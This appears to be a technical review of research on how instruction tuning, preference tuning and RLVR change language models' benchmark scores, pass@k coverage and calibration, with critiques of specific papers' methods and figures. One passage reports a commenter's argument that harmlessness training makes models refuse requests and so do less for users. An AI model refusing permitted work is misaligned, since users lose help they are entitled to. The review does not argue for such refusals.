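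Forgetting was greatest in the categories labelled "culture" and "knowledge", but the labels are misleading. "Culture" consists of two tasks, one about sports and one about recommending films. "Knowledge" includes two sets of general-knowledge questions, but also counting objects and answering questions about short stories. Subjects such as anatomy, law and world religions are in the science and liberal arts categories, where forgetting was between 4% and 9% for the four instruct models in the table. The results are therefore weak evidence that tuning erases facts about the world.

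The prompts may also have contributed to the forgetting in "culture", because only the base models saw worked examples. In the sports task, a model judges whether a sentence about an athlete is plausible, and examples can show what counts as plausible. Giving the tuned models the same examples would show how much the prompts contributed.

Another difference between the prompts probably inflates the gains in maths. Seven of the nine maths tests come from MMLU, a collection of exam-style questions. On MMLU, the tuned models could reason step by step before answering, while the base models had to answer directly.

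Comparisons between two tuned models avoid this problem because both get the same kind of prompt. LIMO, a 32B model made by training Qwen2.5 Instruct on a small set of reasoning examples, gained 9.6% of maths answers and lost 1.3%. The 32B version of s1.1, made the same way, gained 9.4% and lost 3.2%. So reasoning training does improve maths scores when both models are prompted alike. The small size of the datasets suggests that much of the improvement came from using existing knowledge better.

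The paper contradicts itself on the effect of scale. Its summary of instruction tuning says that larger models both forget less and gain less, but its detailed discussion says that their gains increase. For the Qwen2.5 models, both forgetting and gains fall from 3B to 32B. However, the 32B model answered more questions correctly before tuning, so it had fewer wrong answers to correct. By the paper's estimates, the 3B model lost about 17% of the questions it could answer before tuning, and the 32B model lost about 9%. Of the questions they couldn't answer, the 3B model gained about 21% and the 32B model about 30%, so the larger model did better on both measures.

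None of these comparisons isolates preference tuning. Harmon and colleagues group SFT and reinforcement learning together in their analysis of reasoning models. As they warn, both gains and losses may also partly reflect elicitation.

### Preference tuning on its own

Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, isolate a preference-tuning step, but they start from models that developers had already tuned. The "Base" rows in their tables are Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct. They trained each model further with DPO on the helpfulness or harmlessness pairs from Anthropic (Bai and colleagues). The experiment therefore measures how much extra preference tuning hurts performance, which may differ from how much it hurts an SFT model with no earlier preference tuning.

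The benchmarks covered general knowledge, science questions, instruction following, programming and school arithmetic. This table shows how many points the average fell.

| Training pairs | Llama, helpfulness | Llama, harmlessness | Qwen, helpfulness | Qwen, harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 5.35 | 5.42 | 2.31 | 1.49 |
| Random 5% | 2.09 | 1.08 | 1.13 | 0.70 |
| Selected 5% | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.38 | 0.13 |

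Training Llama on all the helpfulness pairs lowered its instruction-following score from 80.6 to 70.7 and its arithmetic score from 84.9 to 76.3. Its general-knowledge score fell only from 68.8 to 66.2. Part of the arithmetic drop could be a difference in format, because a model that follows instructions less well may also give answers in a form the grader can't parse.

Kim and colleagues trace part of the damage to preference pairs in which the starting model already strongly favours one answer. If it favours the preferred answer, there is little left to learn, and if it favours the rejected one, reversing that preference takes a large change to the weights. They divided the pairs into five groups by a risk score based on how strongly the model favoured one answer. Training on the riskiest group lowered Llama's benchmark score by 3.48 points, compared with 0.08 for the safest.

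The other kind has answers of very different lengths. Write r(a) and r(b) for the average change in log-probability per token in the preferred and rejected answers, and n(a) and n(b) for their lengths. The gap that DPO tries to widen is then

n(a)·r(a) − n(b)·r(b)

Suppose the preferred answer has 300 tokens and the rejected one has 100. If training raises the log-probability of every token in both answers by 0.01, the gap between their total log-probabilities grows by 3 − 1 = 2. This lowers the DPO loss, even though the model has not learned to tell good text from bad.

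The selection method avoids both kinds of pair, along with pairs whose wording resembles the benchmarks. It reduces the drop in benchmark scores, but much of the improvement comes from training on less data. For Llama on helpfulness, using a random 5% of the pairs reduced the drop from 5.35 to 2.09 points, and the selection method reduced it to 0.86. On harmlessness, random selection protected benchmark scores almost as well as the selection method, although it taught the preferences less well.

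DPO raised the average benchmark score in the Olmo 3 experiment described earlier. The preferred answers there came from a strong recent model, whereas many of the answers in Anthropic's pairs came from its own 2022 models, so Kim and colleagues may have been training newer models to imitate weaker ones. Whether DPO raises or lowers a score can also depend on what the benchmark measures, since it lowered the safety score of the 8B Tülu 3 model.

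### Is the alignment tax negative?

The online essay *The case for a negative alignment tax* argues that making an AI system safer can also make it more capable. Its main example is RLHF, which reduces toxic output and makes models better at tasks and conversation. Developers would adopt such a method for commercial reasons even if they cared little about safety. The essay cites the gains that Bai and colleagues found in large models, and says that GPT-4 is far more useful than its base version.

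A commenter objects that RLHF combines training for helpfulness with training for harmlessness. Helpfulness training could produce all the gains while harmlessness training makes the model less useful, because a model that refuses some requests can do less for its users. The results of Kim and colleagues give this limited support. Harmlessness training lowered Llama's scores about as much as helpfulness training did, and it lowered Qwen's scores less than helpfulness training did. But their benchmarks contain few requests that a harmless model should refuse, so the scores would mostly not reflect the usefulness lost through refusals.

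Other commenters point out that a method can improve capabilities and still be costly if the same money would have improved them more elsewhere. They also point out that useful by-products of alignment research don't make a safe advanced AI easier to build than a dangerous one. The essay responds to the cost objection that some alignment techniques might be the most cost-effective way to improve certain capabilities. RLHF may well be one of them, but that would show only that it makes the finished product more useful, not that the network has gained new abilities.

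Ouyang and colleagues found that a large gap between a base model and a tuned one can disappear when the prompt includes examples. On a test of classifying film reviews as positive or negative, the 6B GPT-3 got 61.6% right without examples, and the InstructGPT model of the same size got 90.1%. With 15 examples, GPT-3 got 93.0% and InstructGPT 92.3%. Tuning had made an ability GPT-3 already had available without examples.

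Labellers' preferences support the same conclusion, though less strongly. They preferred the largest InstructGPT's outputs to GPT-3's in 85% of comparisons, but in only 71% when GPT-3 was given a prompt with examples. Better prompting thus closed about 40% of the gap between 85% and an even split.

Adding examples to the prompt did not remove every gain from tuning. On RTE, which tests whether one statement follows from another, the 175B GPT-3 scored 61.4% with 15 examples, compared with 76.5% for InstructGPT. SFT alone reached 70.0%, so if tuning did create some ability here, RLHF may not account for most of it. But these scores come from a single prompt format, and GPT-3 might do better with another.

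## Can base models solve problems that tuned models miss when both get many attempts?

Benchmarks usually give a model one attempt at each question, so a model that can solve a problem, but only once in ten tries, will most likely fail it. *Pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct, averaged over the problems in a test. Some base models score lower than their tuned versions at k = 1 but higher when k reaches the tens or hundreds, and researchers disagree about why.

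### How pass@k works

To estimate pass@k for one problem, researchers sample n answers, with n at least as large as k, and count the c correct ones. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), the paper that introduced OpenAI's Codex, uses the estimator

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that k answers drawn from the n are all wrong. With 2 correct answers among 10, pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or 78%. Putting the observed success rate of 20% into 1 − (1 − 0.2)^5 gives only 67%, and this shortcut comes out too low on average, whereas the estimator is unbiased. It does assume that the n answers are independent draws from the model, as *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) points out.

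Suppose a base model solves each problem on 20% of its tries, while its tuned version solves 80% of the problems on every try and never solves the rest.

| Attempts (k) | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 80% |
| 5 | 67% | 80% |
| 8 | 83% | 80% |
| 20 | 99% | 80% |

If the base model's correct answers come from real solutions, a fifth of the problems went from solvable in about five tries to unsolvable after tuning. The tuned model may still be able to produce those solutions but give them too little probability to appear, which would be suppression, or it may have lost the ability to produce them.

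If every problem has five answer options, a model that picks at random gets exactly the base model's scores in the table. The tuned model might solve 80% of the problems by correct reasoning and consistently get the rest wrong, and it would still score below random guessing at k = 20.

### Twenty attempts at school arithmetic

In *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026) compared eight base models with their instruct versions at pass@20. These are some of their results on GSM8K, a school arithmetic test.

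| Model | Base, no examples | Tuned, no examples | Base, eight examples | Tuned, eight examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 86.5 | 84.8 | 83.3 | 85.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 97.7 | 67.0 | 96.2 | 97.4 |
| Llama3-70B | 90.8 | 58.2 | 95.4 | 91.5 |
| Kimi-K2 | 98.9 | 67.6 | 97.9 | 95.8 |

For Llama3-70B, the base model's lead shrinks from 32.7 points to 3.9 when the prompt includes eight worked examples. The examples contain no answers to the test questions, so most of the original gap must come from elicitation or format.

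Format seems the more likely cause. Munjal and colleagues told the tuned models to return their reasoning and answer in JSON, a structured data format. The base models could write freely, and a small language model then picked out their answers. Without examples, the tuned version of Kimi-K2, which has about a trillion parameters, scores 17 points below the tuned Qwen3-0.6B, though it is hard to believe that the larger model is worse at school arithmetic.

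The base and tuned models also generated their attempts differently. For the base models, Munjal and colleagues used chain-of-thought decoding, which starts one answer with each of the 20 most likely first tokens and completes it by always choosing the most likely next token. The 20 attempts therefore all begin differently. The tuned models gave 20 ordinary samples at a temperature of 0.05, which raises each token's probability to the 20th power before rescaling. If only two tokens are possible, with probabilities of 60% and 40%, the more likely one is then chosen 99.97% of the time. The tuned models' 20 attempts were therefore nearly identical, and their pass@20 is probably close to their pass@1. Munjal and colleagues leave the use of identical sampling methods to future work.

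On Math-500, a set of harder problems, the choice of grader explains much of the gap. With the standard grader, the base Qwen3-14B scores 10.8 points higher than its tuned version. With another grader, Math-Verify, that lead falls to 0.8 points, and the 8B model's gap falls from 12.4 points to zero. Neither grader is reliable. In one case, Math-Verify rejected a correct answer of one quarter because the model had used a different LaTeX command for the fraction.

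The results on MedCalc, a test of clinical calculations, probably contain errors. The scores for the base versions of SmolLM-3B and Llama3-3B are identical in six of seven categories and differ by less than a point in the seventh, even though these models are 30 points apart on GSM8K. The scores for the base Qwen3-0.6B with one example also match those for the base Qwen3-8B with none in every category. Until someone checks these figures, they are poor evidence that base models do better on unfamiliar subjects.

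The remaining evidence is that several large base models slightly outperform their tuned versions on GSM8K when the prompt includes eight examples. Only the base models had varied attempts, so even these small leads may come from that difference rather than from the weights.

### Reinforcement learning and the crossover

The main dispute over pass@k concerns RLVR, which is not preference tuning. The dispute is still useful here because many of the experiments apply reinforcement learning to a base model without SFT first.

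Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, gave both models in each pair the same prompt, without examples, and the same sampling settings. On mathematics, the RLVR models scored higher with one attempt (k = 1), but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and maths problems, the 32B base model scored about 9 points higher than its RLVR counterpart at k = 128. This pattern also became stronger during training. In one run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

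Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR makes models find solutions more efficiently but adds no new ones. As evidence, they report that the base model assigns high probability to the reasoning that the RLVR model writes. That test used only two problems and measured average probability per token, which can be high for a long solution even if the model almost never generates it.

Distillation, which trains a model on reasoning written by a stronger one, had a different effect. A 7B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored above its base model at every k. By the definitions used here, distillation created this ability, or at least brought out one that the base model did not show in hundreds of attempts.

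### Lucky answers

Much of the debate relies on AIME, an American mathematics contest with 30 problems a year. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a model given enough attempts can get many answers right by luck. Guessing uniformly at random would give a pass@1024 of 64% and a pass@8192 of 99.97%. Real models don't guess uniformly, but a high score with that many attempts doesn't by itself show that a model can solve the problems.

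Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, counted an attempt as correct only if both the answer and the reasoning were correct. They compared the base Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, an RLVR model trained from it. On ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up, as Yue and colleagues had found. On the stricter measure, the RLVR model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and 2025 up to k = 1024. Its advantage was less clear on Math-500 and another contest set, AMC23, where the base model could already find sound solutions in a few tries. It showed no improvement on Minerva.

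Wen and colleagues had too many solutions to read, so they used an 8B reasoning model to judge them. They ran it several times on each solution and checked some of its verdicts by hand. But the judge model might favour the thorough style that RLVR models write in, or reject a base model's correct solution for skipping steps. Either error would give the RLVR model an undeserved advantage.

Yue and colleagues had also checked for lucky guesses by reading the solutions to problems that a model answered correctly less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the RLVR model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the counts were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6, leaving out one ambiguous case for the base model. So base models can solve some very hard problems with sound reasoning, but six AIME problems are too few to show how much of the crossover is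 due to luck.

Programming problems give better evidence, since a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by chance. Yue and colleagues found the same crossover on these problems. But the starting models in those experiments were already instruction-tuned or distilled, so the results show that RLVR can narrow the set of problems a tuned model solves, but provide little evidence about base models.

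### Longer training

Another reply is that the early runs were too short. ProRL, a training recipe from Nvidia, runs RLVR for much longer and on more kinds of task, including logic puzzles. Its starting point was a 1.5B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which is not a base model in the sense used here. In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) tested ProRL's models with up to 16,384 attempts per problem. Four of the paper's eight authors had also worked on ProRL.

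The second ProRL model solved 48 problems that its starting model never solved, and failed on 175 that the starting model did solve. Some of these changes must be due to chance, because a rare success can appear in one run and not in the next. But chance alone should produce about as many gains as losses.

Results varied widely by task. On one hard graph-colouring task, the first ProRL model got 96% right in one attempt, against 12% for the starting model, but both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On three other puzzles, including a version of graph colouring with 20 vertices, ProRL stayed ahead at the largest budget shown. On a task about counting animals' legs, ProRL led by 28% to 4% with one attempt but trailed by 30% to 40% with 1,024. Longer training can therefore extend what a model solves, at least within any realistic number of attempts, but it added fewer solvable problems than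 it removed.

Wu and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same dataset with RLVR and with SFT. On Minerva, the RLVR model scored 40.8% with a single attempt and the SFT model scored 36.0%. With 256 attempts, the SFT model scored higher, at 66.9% to 55.2%, and SFT caused no net loss of solved problems on any of six tests. Since both runs used the same starting model and problems, the training method caused RLVR's loss of coverage. SFT had the advantage of complete solutions to imitate, while RLVR's only feedback was whether the model's own answers were right.

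### Why rewarding correct answers can lose some

According to the formula for the optimum of reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers can only raise their total probability on each prompt. Some correct answers nevertheless disappear in practice, so the losses must come from the ways real training departs from that optimum.

One such departure is limited sampling. If a model solves a problem on 2% of tries and training samples eight attempts, there is an 85% chance that none of them is correct. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that the model can settle on a wrong approach to such problems before it samples a right one.

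Training also continues long after it has stopped helping. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes through a set of maths problems. On two harder tests, pass@1 rose only from 37.3% to 37.7% between the fifth pass and the last, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. When they trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 on difficult tests rose above the base model's. Training on such problems can work because their scheme penalises wrong answers, which pushes the model away from approaches that fail.

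Chen and colleagues also found that during ordinary RLVR, the model began to solve some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but it stopped solving a larger number. They take the new successes as evidence that RLVR extends what the model can do. The base model may already have been able to solve some of these problems, because a model that solves a problem on 0.3% of tries has a 46% chance of failing all 256. The restricted training is more convincing evidence, since it raised the score for the whole test.

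The third cause is that problems share strategies. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Liu, 2026) treats a model as choosing among a fixed set of strategies. Suppose 70% of problems can be solved only with algebra and 30% only with a diagram, and the base model tries each strategy half the time. Its pass@1 is 50% and its pass@20 is almost 100%. If training makes it choose algebra 99.9% of the time, pass@1 rises to 70% but pass@20 falls to 71%. Liu proves that when each strategy is the only way to solve some problems, any gain in pass@1 lowers success on at least one problem. If one strategy is at least as good as the others on every problem, pass@1 can rise without lowering success on any of them.

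Liu concludes that reinforcement learning "cannot widen the reasoning frontier". But Liu assumes that the list of strategies and how well each one works are fixed, so training can never improve a strategy or combine two into a new one. Whether real training does that is the point in dispute. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that it can if developers order the problems well, since a model trained with ordinary RLVR learns little from problems it never solves.

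### Better sampling from base models

If RLVR only makes existing solutions more likely, a better way of sampling from the base model should have the same effect. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tested this with power sampling, which raises the probability of each complete answer to a power α and then rescales the results so they sum to 1.

Lowering the temperature sharpens the probabilities of one token at a time, whereas power sampling sharpens the probabilities of whole solutions. Suppose a model starts a solution with "Let" 60% of the time and "Since" 40%. "Let" has six equally likely continuations and "Since" has only one, so each "Let" solution has a probability of 10% and the "Since" solution has 40%. At a temperature of 0.25, the model starts with "Let" 84% of the time. Power sampling with α = 4 chooses the "Since" solution 98% of the time.

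Computing this exactly would require adding up the probabilities of all possible answers. Karan and Du instead have the model repeatedly rewrite parts of a draft, and they keep or reject each change so that drafts appear in roughly the right proportions. They report single-attempt results on par with reinforcement learning (RL), without training or an outside signal. *Power-SMC* (2026) reaches similar accuracy 7 to 40 times faster and finds that the base model keeps improving with extra attempts after RL-trained models have stopped.

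Power sampling did much worse in a later test. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) applied it to three base models and compared the results with their own RLVR-trained versions of those models. On Math-500, power sampling recovered only 18% to 27% of the gain from RLVR. On AIME, it brought no consistent gain, and the share of responses without a final answer rose from 12% to 22%. All methods had a limit of 8,192 tokens per response, and power sampling might do better with a higher limit. Differences in the base models and in the RLVR training might also explain why Karan and Du saw larger benefits.

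Zhang and colleagues then looked for what power sampling had missed, using Qwen3-4B. RLVR had raised the model's single-attempt AIME score from 10.0% to 19.3%. Making the base model begin every response with "Alright", as the RLVR model does, raised its score to 13.2%. That word contains no information about any particular problem, so about a third of the gain is elicitation. They also had the base model write the solutions but substituted the RLVR model's top token wherever the two models' top choices differed. These substitutions changed about 4% of tokens and raised the score to 18.4%, which recovered 90% of the gain.

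The 4% figure doesn't measure how much of what the model needed came from RLVR, because the RLVR model picks those tokens for each problem and each one changes everything that follows. Responses nearly doubled in length, from about 3,200 tokens to 6,200. The experiment shows that the base model can carry out most of a good solution if something else makes a few decisions, but it doesn't show that the base model could have made those decisions itself.

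With 256 attempts, the mixed method also solved 67.5% of problems, compared with 61.4% for the RLVR model alone. Adding the base model can therefore recover some of the coverage lost in RLVR with almost no loss of accuracy, but running both models at every step makes this impractical.

### What carries over to preference tuning

Training on a reward can reduce the range of problems a model solves even when the reward is for being correct. Preference tuning has less protection against this, because a labeller may prefer a clear wrong answer to a clumsy right one. But the size of the effect may not be the same, because preference tuning uses different prompts, usually starts from an SFT model and often runs for less time. Models can also differ in variety without differing in coverage, since Karouzos and colleagues found equal pass@16 across the Olmo 3 lineages.

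A crossover by itself also doesn't show whether tuning suppressed an ability or removed it. Yue and colleagues raised the RLVR model's temperature until its output was as random as the base model's. Its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. Worked examples or a different opening might close more of the gap.

A direct test would sample an SFT checkpoint and the DPO or RLHF model trained from it several hundred times per problem, with the same prompts and settings. Using programming problems with thorough tests would mostly rule out lucky guesses, and sampling the SFT model a second time would show how many rare successes appear or disappear by chance.

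## Why are tuned models worse calibrated, and is their knowledge of uncertainty gone?

A model is *calibrated* when its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Base models often come close to this, while their tuned versions are usually overconfident. A tuned model may have lost the information about which of its answers are doubtful, or it may still have it but express it on a distorted scale.

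*Expected calibration error* (ECE) measures the mismatch. Researchers sort a model's answers into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |accuracy in bin − confidence in bin|

In this invented example, both models get 700 of 1,000 questions right.

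| Confidence | Base model: answers | Base model: right | Tuned model: answers | Tuned model: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 400 | 200 (50%) | 100 | 40 (40%) |
| 80% | 400 | 312 (78%) | 200 | 110 (55%) |
| 95% | 200 | 188 (94%) | 700 | 550 (79%) |

The base model's ECE is 0.4 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.01, or 0.01. The tuned model's ECE is 0.1 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.25 + 0.7 × 0.164, or about 0.175.

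The tuned model's confidence is still informative, because its accuracy rises from 40% to 79% as its confidence rises. Replacing each stated confidence with the matching accuracy in the table, such as 79% for "95%" and 55% for "80%", would reduce the ECE to zero. ECE alone doesn't show whether a model can tell which of its answers are more likely to be right. A model that reported 70% confidence on all 1,000 questions would have an ECE of zero here, but its confidence wouldn't help a reader decide which answers to doubt.

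AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half, so 0.5 means that confidence is useless for telling them apart. In the example, it is 0.72 for the base model and 0.65 for the tuned model. Relabelling the scale would therefore fix the tuned model's ECE, but its confidence would still be somewhat worse than the base model's at separating right answers from wrong ones. The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better, and it reflects both poor calibration and poor separation.

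Researchers also measure a model's confidence in different ways. On a multiple-choice question, they can read the probability of the token "A", "B", "C" or "D". For free text, many average the probabilities of all the tokens, but this average depends on wording. If a model writes "The capital of Australia is Canberra" with 98% probability on each of the first five words and 50% on "Canberra", the average is 90%. Researchers can instead sample many answers, group those that mean the same thing and take the share of the largest group, which would be about 50% here if Canberra is the most common answer. They can also ask the model to state its confidence, as a percentage or in words such as "high". In a related method, P(True), they ask the model whether an answer is correct and read the probability of "true".

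### The early evidence

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., Anthropic, 2022) reported that large base models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. Versions tuned with RLHF looked badly calibrated, but raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed this. A temperature of T raises each probability to the power 1/T before rescaling, so with two options, 2.5 turns a probability of 99% into 86%, and 90% into 71%.

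This repair suggests that RLHF had mostly sharpened the probabilities. If tuning raised every probability to the power 2.5, a 70% answer would become an 89% answer, and a temperature of 2.5 would undo the change exactly. Applying the same temperature to every question adds no information about which ones the model gets wrong, so that information must already have been in the tuned model's probabilities.

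OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report gave the best-known comparison. On a subset of MMLU's exam questions, expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.007 before post-training to 0.074 after it. The comparison covers post-training as a whole, so it doesn't show how much of the increase came from RLHF.

### Why next-token training produces calibration

Nobody trains base models to report how sure they are. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) explains why they should become calibrated anyway. If a model is miscalibrated, its text predictions can easily be improved, and training should make that improvement.

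Suppose that a base model puts 70% of its probability on one meaning, such as all the ways of saying "Canberra", and that across many questions where it does this, the most likely meaning is right only 60% of the time. Multiply the probability of every string with that meaning by exp(τ) and rescale. If c is the model's confidence in that meaning, and y is 1 when the reference answer has the same meaning and 0 otherwise, the prediction loss on one question changes by

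log(1 + c(exp(τ) − 1)) − τy

At τ = 0 the slope of this expression is c − y. Averaged over all the questions with confidence c, the slope is confidence minus accuracy, here 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1. Because the slope is positive, a negative τ lowers the loss. The best τ brings confidence down to 60% and reduces the loss by about 0.023 nats per question (a nat is the unit of loss when using natural logarithms). If confidence had equalled accuracy, the slope would have been zero and no τ would have helped. Nakkiran and colleagues prove in general that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no such adjustment, with τ chosen separately for each confidence level, lowers its loss.

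The rest of the argument is less secure because it depends on two assumptions. The first is that pretraining makes every improvement the network could easily learn. The paper supports this with an earlier theorem that proves something similar but weaker. The second is that this particular improvement is easy to learn, even though the network must make it one token at a time. To lower the probability of every Canberra-type answer, the model has to compute how likely it is to give one before it writes the first word. It has to predict the distribution of its own answers, but not which answer is right. The paper proves only that a small addition to the network could make this improvement, provided the network can compute how likely each kind of answer is as it writes.

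At its optimum, RLHF also multiplies probabilities by an exponential, with the reward in place of τ. But even a reward that perfectly tracks correctness doesn't penalise overconfidence the way prediction loss does. Suppose that on a large group of questions, the model can do no better than give 70% to one answer and 30% to another, and the first is right 70% of the time. Answering in those proportions earns the reward on 58% of attempts (0.7² + 0.3²), while always giving the first answer earns it on 70%. Maximising reward therefore pushes confidence towards 100% while accuracy stays at 70%. A KL penalty stops the model before it reaches 100% but doesn't remove the pressure.

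### Testing the theory

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on models from 0.5B to about 70B parameters, including the Qwen, Mistral and Llama families. They used two sets of maths questions and two of factual questions, TriviaQA and the harder SimpleQA. They included five worked examples in each prompt, sampled 50 answers at temperature 1 and grouped the answers by meaning. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, but many of the tuned models were overconfident. Size made no clear difference to the base models' calibration, although larger base models had done better in earlier multiple-choice tests.

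Base models also became miscalibrated when they reasoned step by step. The theory predicts this because a model usually can't anticipate the result of a long calculation before starting it. On maths problems, base models that reasoned first were underconfident. If 30 of 50 solutions reach the right answer and the other 20 give various wrong answers, the model's confidence is 60%, even though its most common answer is right. The same models were calibrated on the same problems when they answered immediately, so neither maths nor tuning explains the miscalibration.

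The theory also predicts that a model will be better calibrated when it is easier to predict, from the question alone, how its answers will be distributed. To test this, the researchers added a small module to Qwen2.5 base models and trained it to make that prediction, which doesn't require knowing the correct answers. The models for which this worked best were also the best calibrated. This supports the theory more strongly than the base-versus-tuned contrast, which many other theories would also predict.

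Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of the same 7B model: the Mistral base model, a version after SFT, and a version after SFT and DPO. The DPO model was much worse calibrated than the other two. This fits the theory, since SFT uses the same prediction loss as pretraining and DPO does not.

*BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a less favourable result for SFT. On TriviaQA, OLMo 2 7B had an ECE of 0.163 after SFT, 0.196 after DPO and 0.212 after RLVR, so about three-quarters of the final figure was present before any preference tuning.

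Part of the disagreement may come from the measure. Tan and colleagues averaged token probabilities, which rewards fluent phrasing, as the Canberra example shows. They also tried semantic entropy, which measures how widely sampled answers differ in meaning. Its ECE fell from 0.258 after SFT to 0.197 after DPO and 0.191 after RLVR. The ranking of the stages can therefore reverse with the choice of measure, though this doesn't show that DPO improved calibration, because an entropy rescaled to run from 0 to 1 isn't a probability.

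The theory also allows for SFT to harm calibration, even though SFT uses the right kind of loss. It predicts calibration only on text like the training data, and example conversations may have little in common with a trivia quiz. It also assumes that developers stop training before the loss on new text starts to rise. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that image classifiers are often overconfident because their developers keep training for accuracy after the test loss has started to rise. The same can happen with SFT. OpenAI trained InstructGPT's SFT models for 16 passes through the data because labellers preferred the result, although the validation loss began to rise after the first pass.

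### How much the chat template adds

The chat template itself could change a tuned model's confidence. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested six pairs of Llama, Qwen and Gemma models on MMLU. They ran three of the four conditions in the two-by-two design described earlier, leaving out the base model with a template. These are the averages over the six pairs.

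| Model and prompt | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Base, plain text | 68.1% | 0.062 |
| Tuned, plain text | 71.8% | 0.193 |
| Tuned, chat template | 72.9% | 0.220 |

The change of weights accounts for 83% of the rise in ECE and the template for the other 17%. Since accuracy went up, the tuned models did not become overconfident by getting worse at the questions. The effect varied a great deal between models. Llama 3.1 70B went from 0.057 to 0.109 with the template, and Gemma 3 4B from 0.062 to 0.421. The tuned Gemma model was right 58% of the time, so its ECE is about what a model would get if it were completely certain of every choice. (The paper describes scoring the probabilities of all four options, but an ECE this large is hard to reach unless only the chosen option counts.)

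### Confident errors in "The Alignment Paradox"

In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied wrong answers given with at least 95% confidence, the errors that matter most to anyone who relies on a confidence threshold. They asked five pairs of models 22,267 factual questions from TriviaQA and from PopQA, which includes many questions about obscure subjects. They measured confidence as the geometric mean, a type of average, of the token probabilities. The last column below, calculated from the paper's counts, shows how often answers with at least 95% confidence were right.

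| Model | Confident errors, base → tuned | Accuracy (%), base → tuned | ECE, base → tuned | Confident answers that were right (%), base → tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 97 → 1,366 | 52.3 → 41.6 | 0.097 → 0.378 | 96 → 75 |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 → 1,768 | 45.9 → 37.9 | 0.042 → 0.400 | 97 → 74 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 38 → 596 | 55.3 → 45.6 | 0.018 → 0.262 | 97 → 89 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 56 → 560 | 57.7 → 47.6 | 0.017 → 0.264 | 97 → 89 |
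| Qwen3-14B | 104 → 2,061 | 51.0 → 43.4 | 0.066 → 0.371 | 96 → 77 |

Tuning multiplied the number of confident errors by 10 to 35, partly because tuned models are highly confident more often, including when they are right. Qwen3-8B gave 1,935 answers above the 95% confidence threshold before tuning and 6,908 after it. As a share of confident answers, errors rose by a factor of about 3 to 10. That is still a serious failure, because at most 5% of answers above the threshold should be wrong, and 11% to 26% of the tuned models' answers were.

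The 8 to 11 point fall in accuracy raises ECE by itself, since a model that keeps the same confidence but gets fewer answers right becomes more overconfident. The fall may be partly due to the prompts, because only the base models saw worked examples. More worryingly, another table in the paper shows accuracy rising after tuning. In that table, Mistral-7B rises from 28.5% to 38.2% on PopQA and from 45.1% to 59.6% on TriviaQA, but in the main results it falls from 52.3% to 41.6% on the two sets combined. These results can't both be right if they cover the same models and questions.

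The counts of confident errors are also inconsistent. In the paper's test of chat templates, Mistral-7B's errors rise from 63 to 1,630 after tuning, instead of from 97 to 1,366. Qwen3-8B's rise from 92 to 924 instead of from 50 to 1,768, a 10-fold increase instead of a 35-fold one. For the base version of LLaMA-3.1-8B, different tables give 38, 23 and 63 errors on the same number of questions. Every set of counts shows a large increase after tuning, so the direction of the effect seems reliable, but its size is uncertain.

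Huang and colleagues attribute most of the increase to changed weights, because tuned models still made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as base models without the chat template. But that ratio doesn't measure the template's contribution, which is how much removing the template reduces the number of extra confident errors tuned models make compared with base models.

| Model | Base | Tuned, template | Tuned, bare prompt | Excess removed with the template |
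|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 | 49% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 18 | 637 | 108 | 85% |
| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 924 | 378 | 66% |

Removing the template eliminated about half of the excess errors in one model and well over half in the other two. This contradicts the claim that the weights account for most of the excess errors, but it doesn't establish that the template does.

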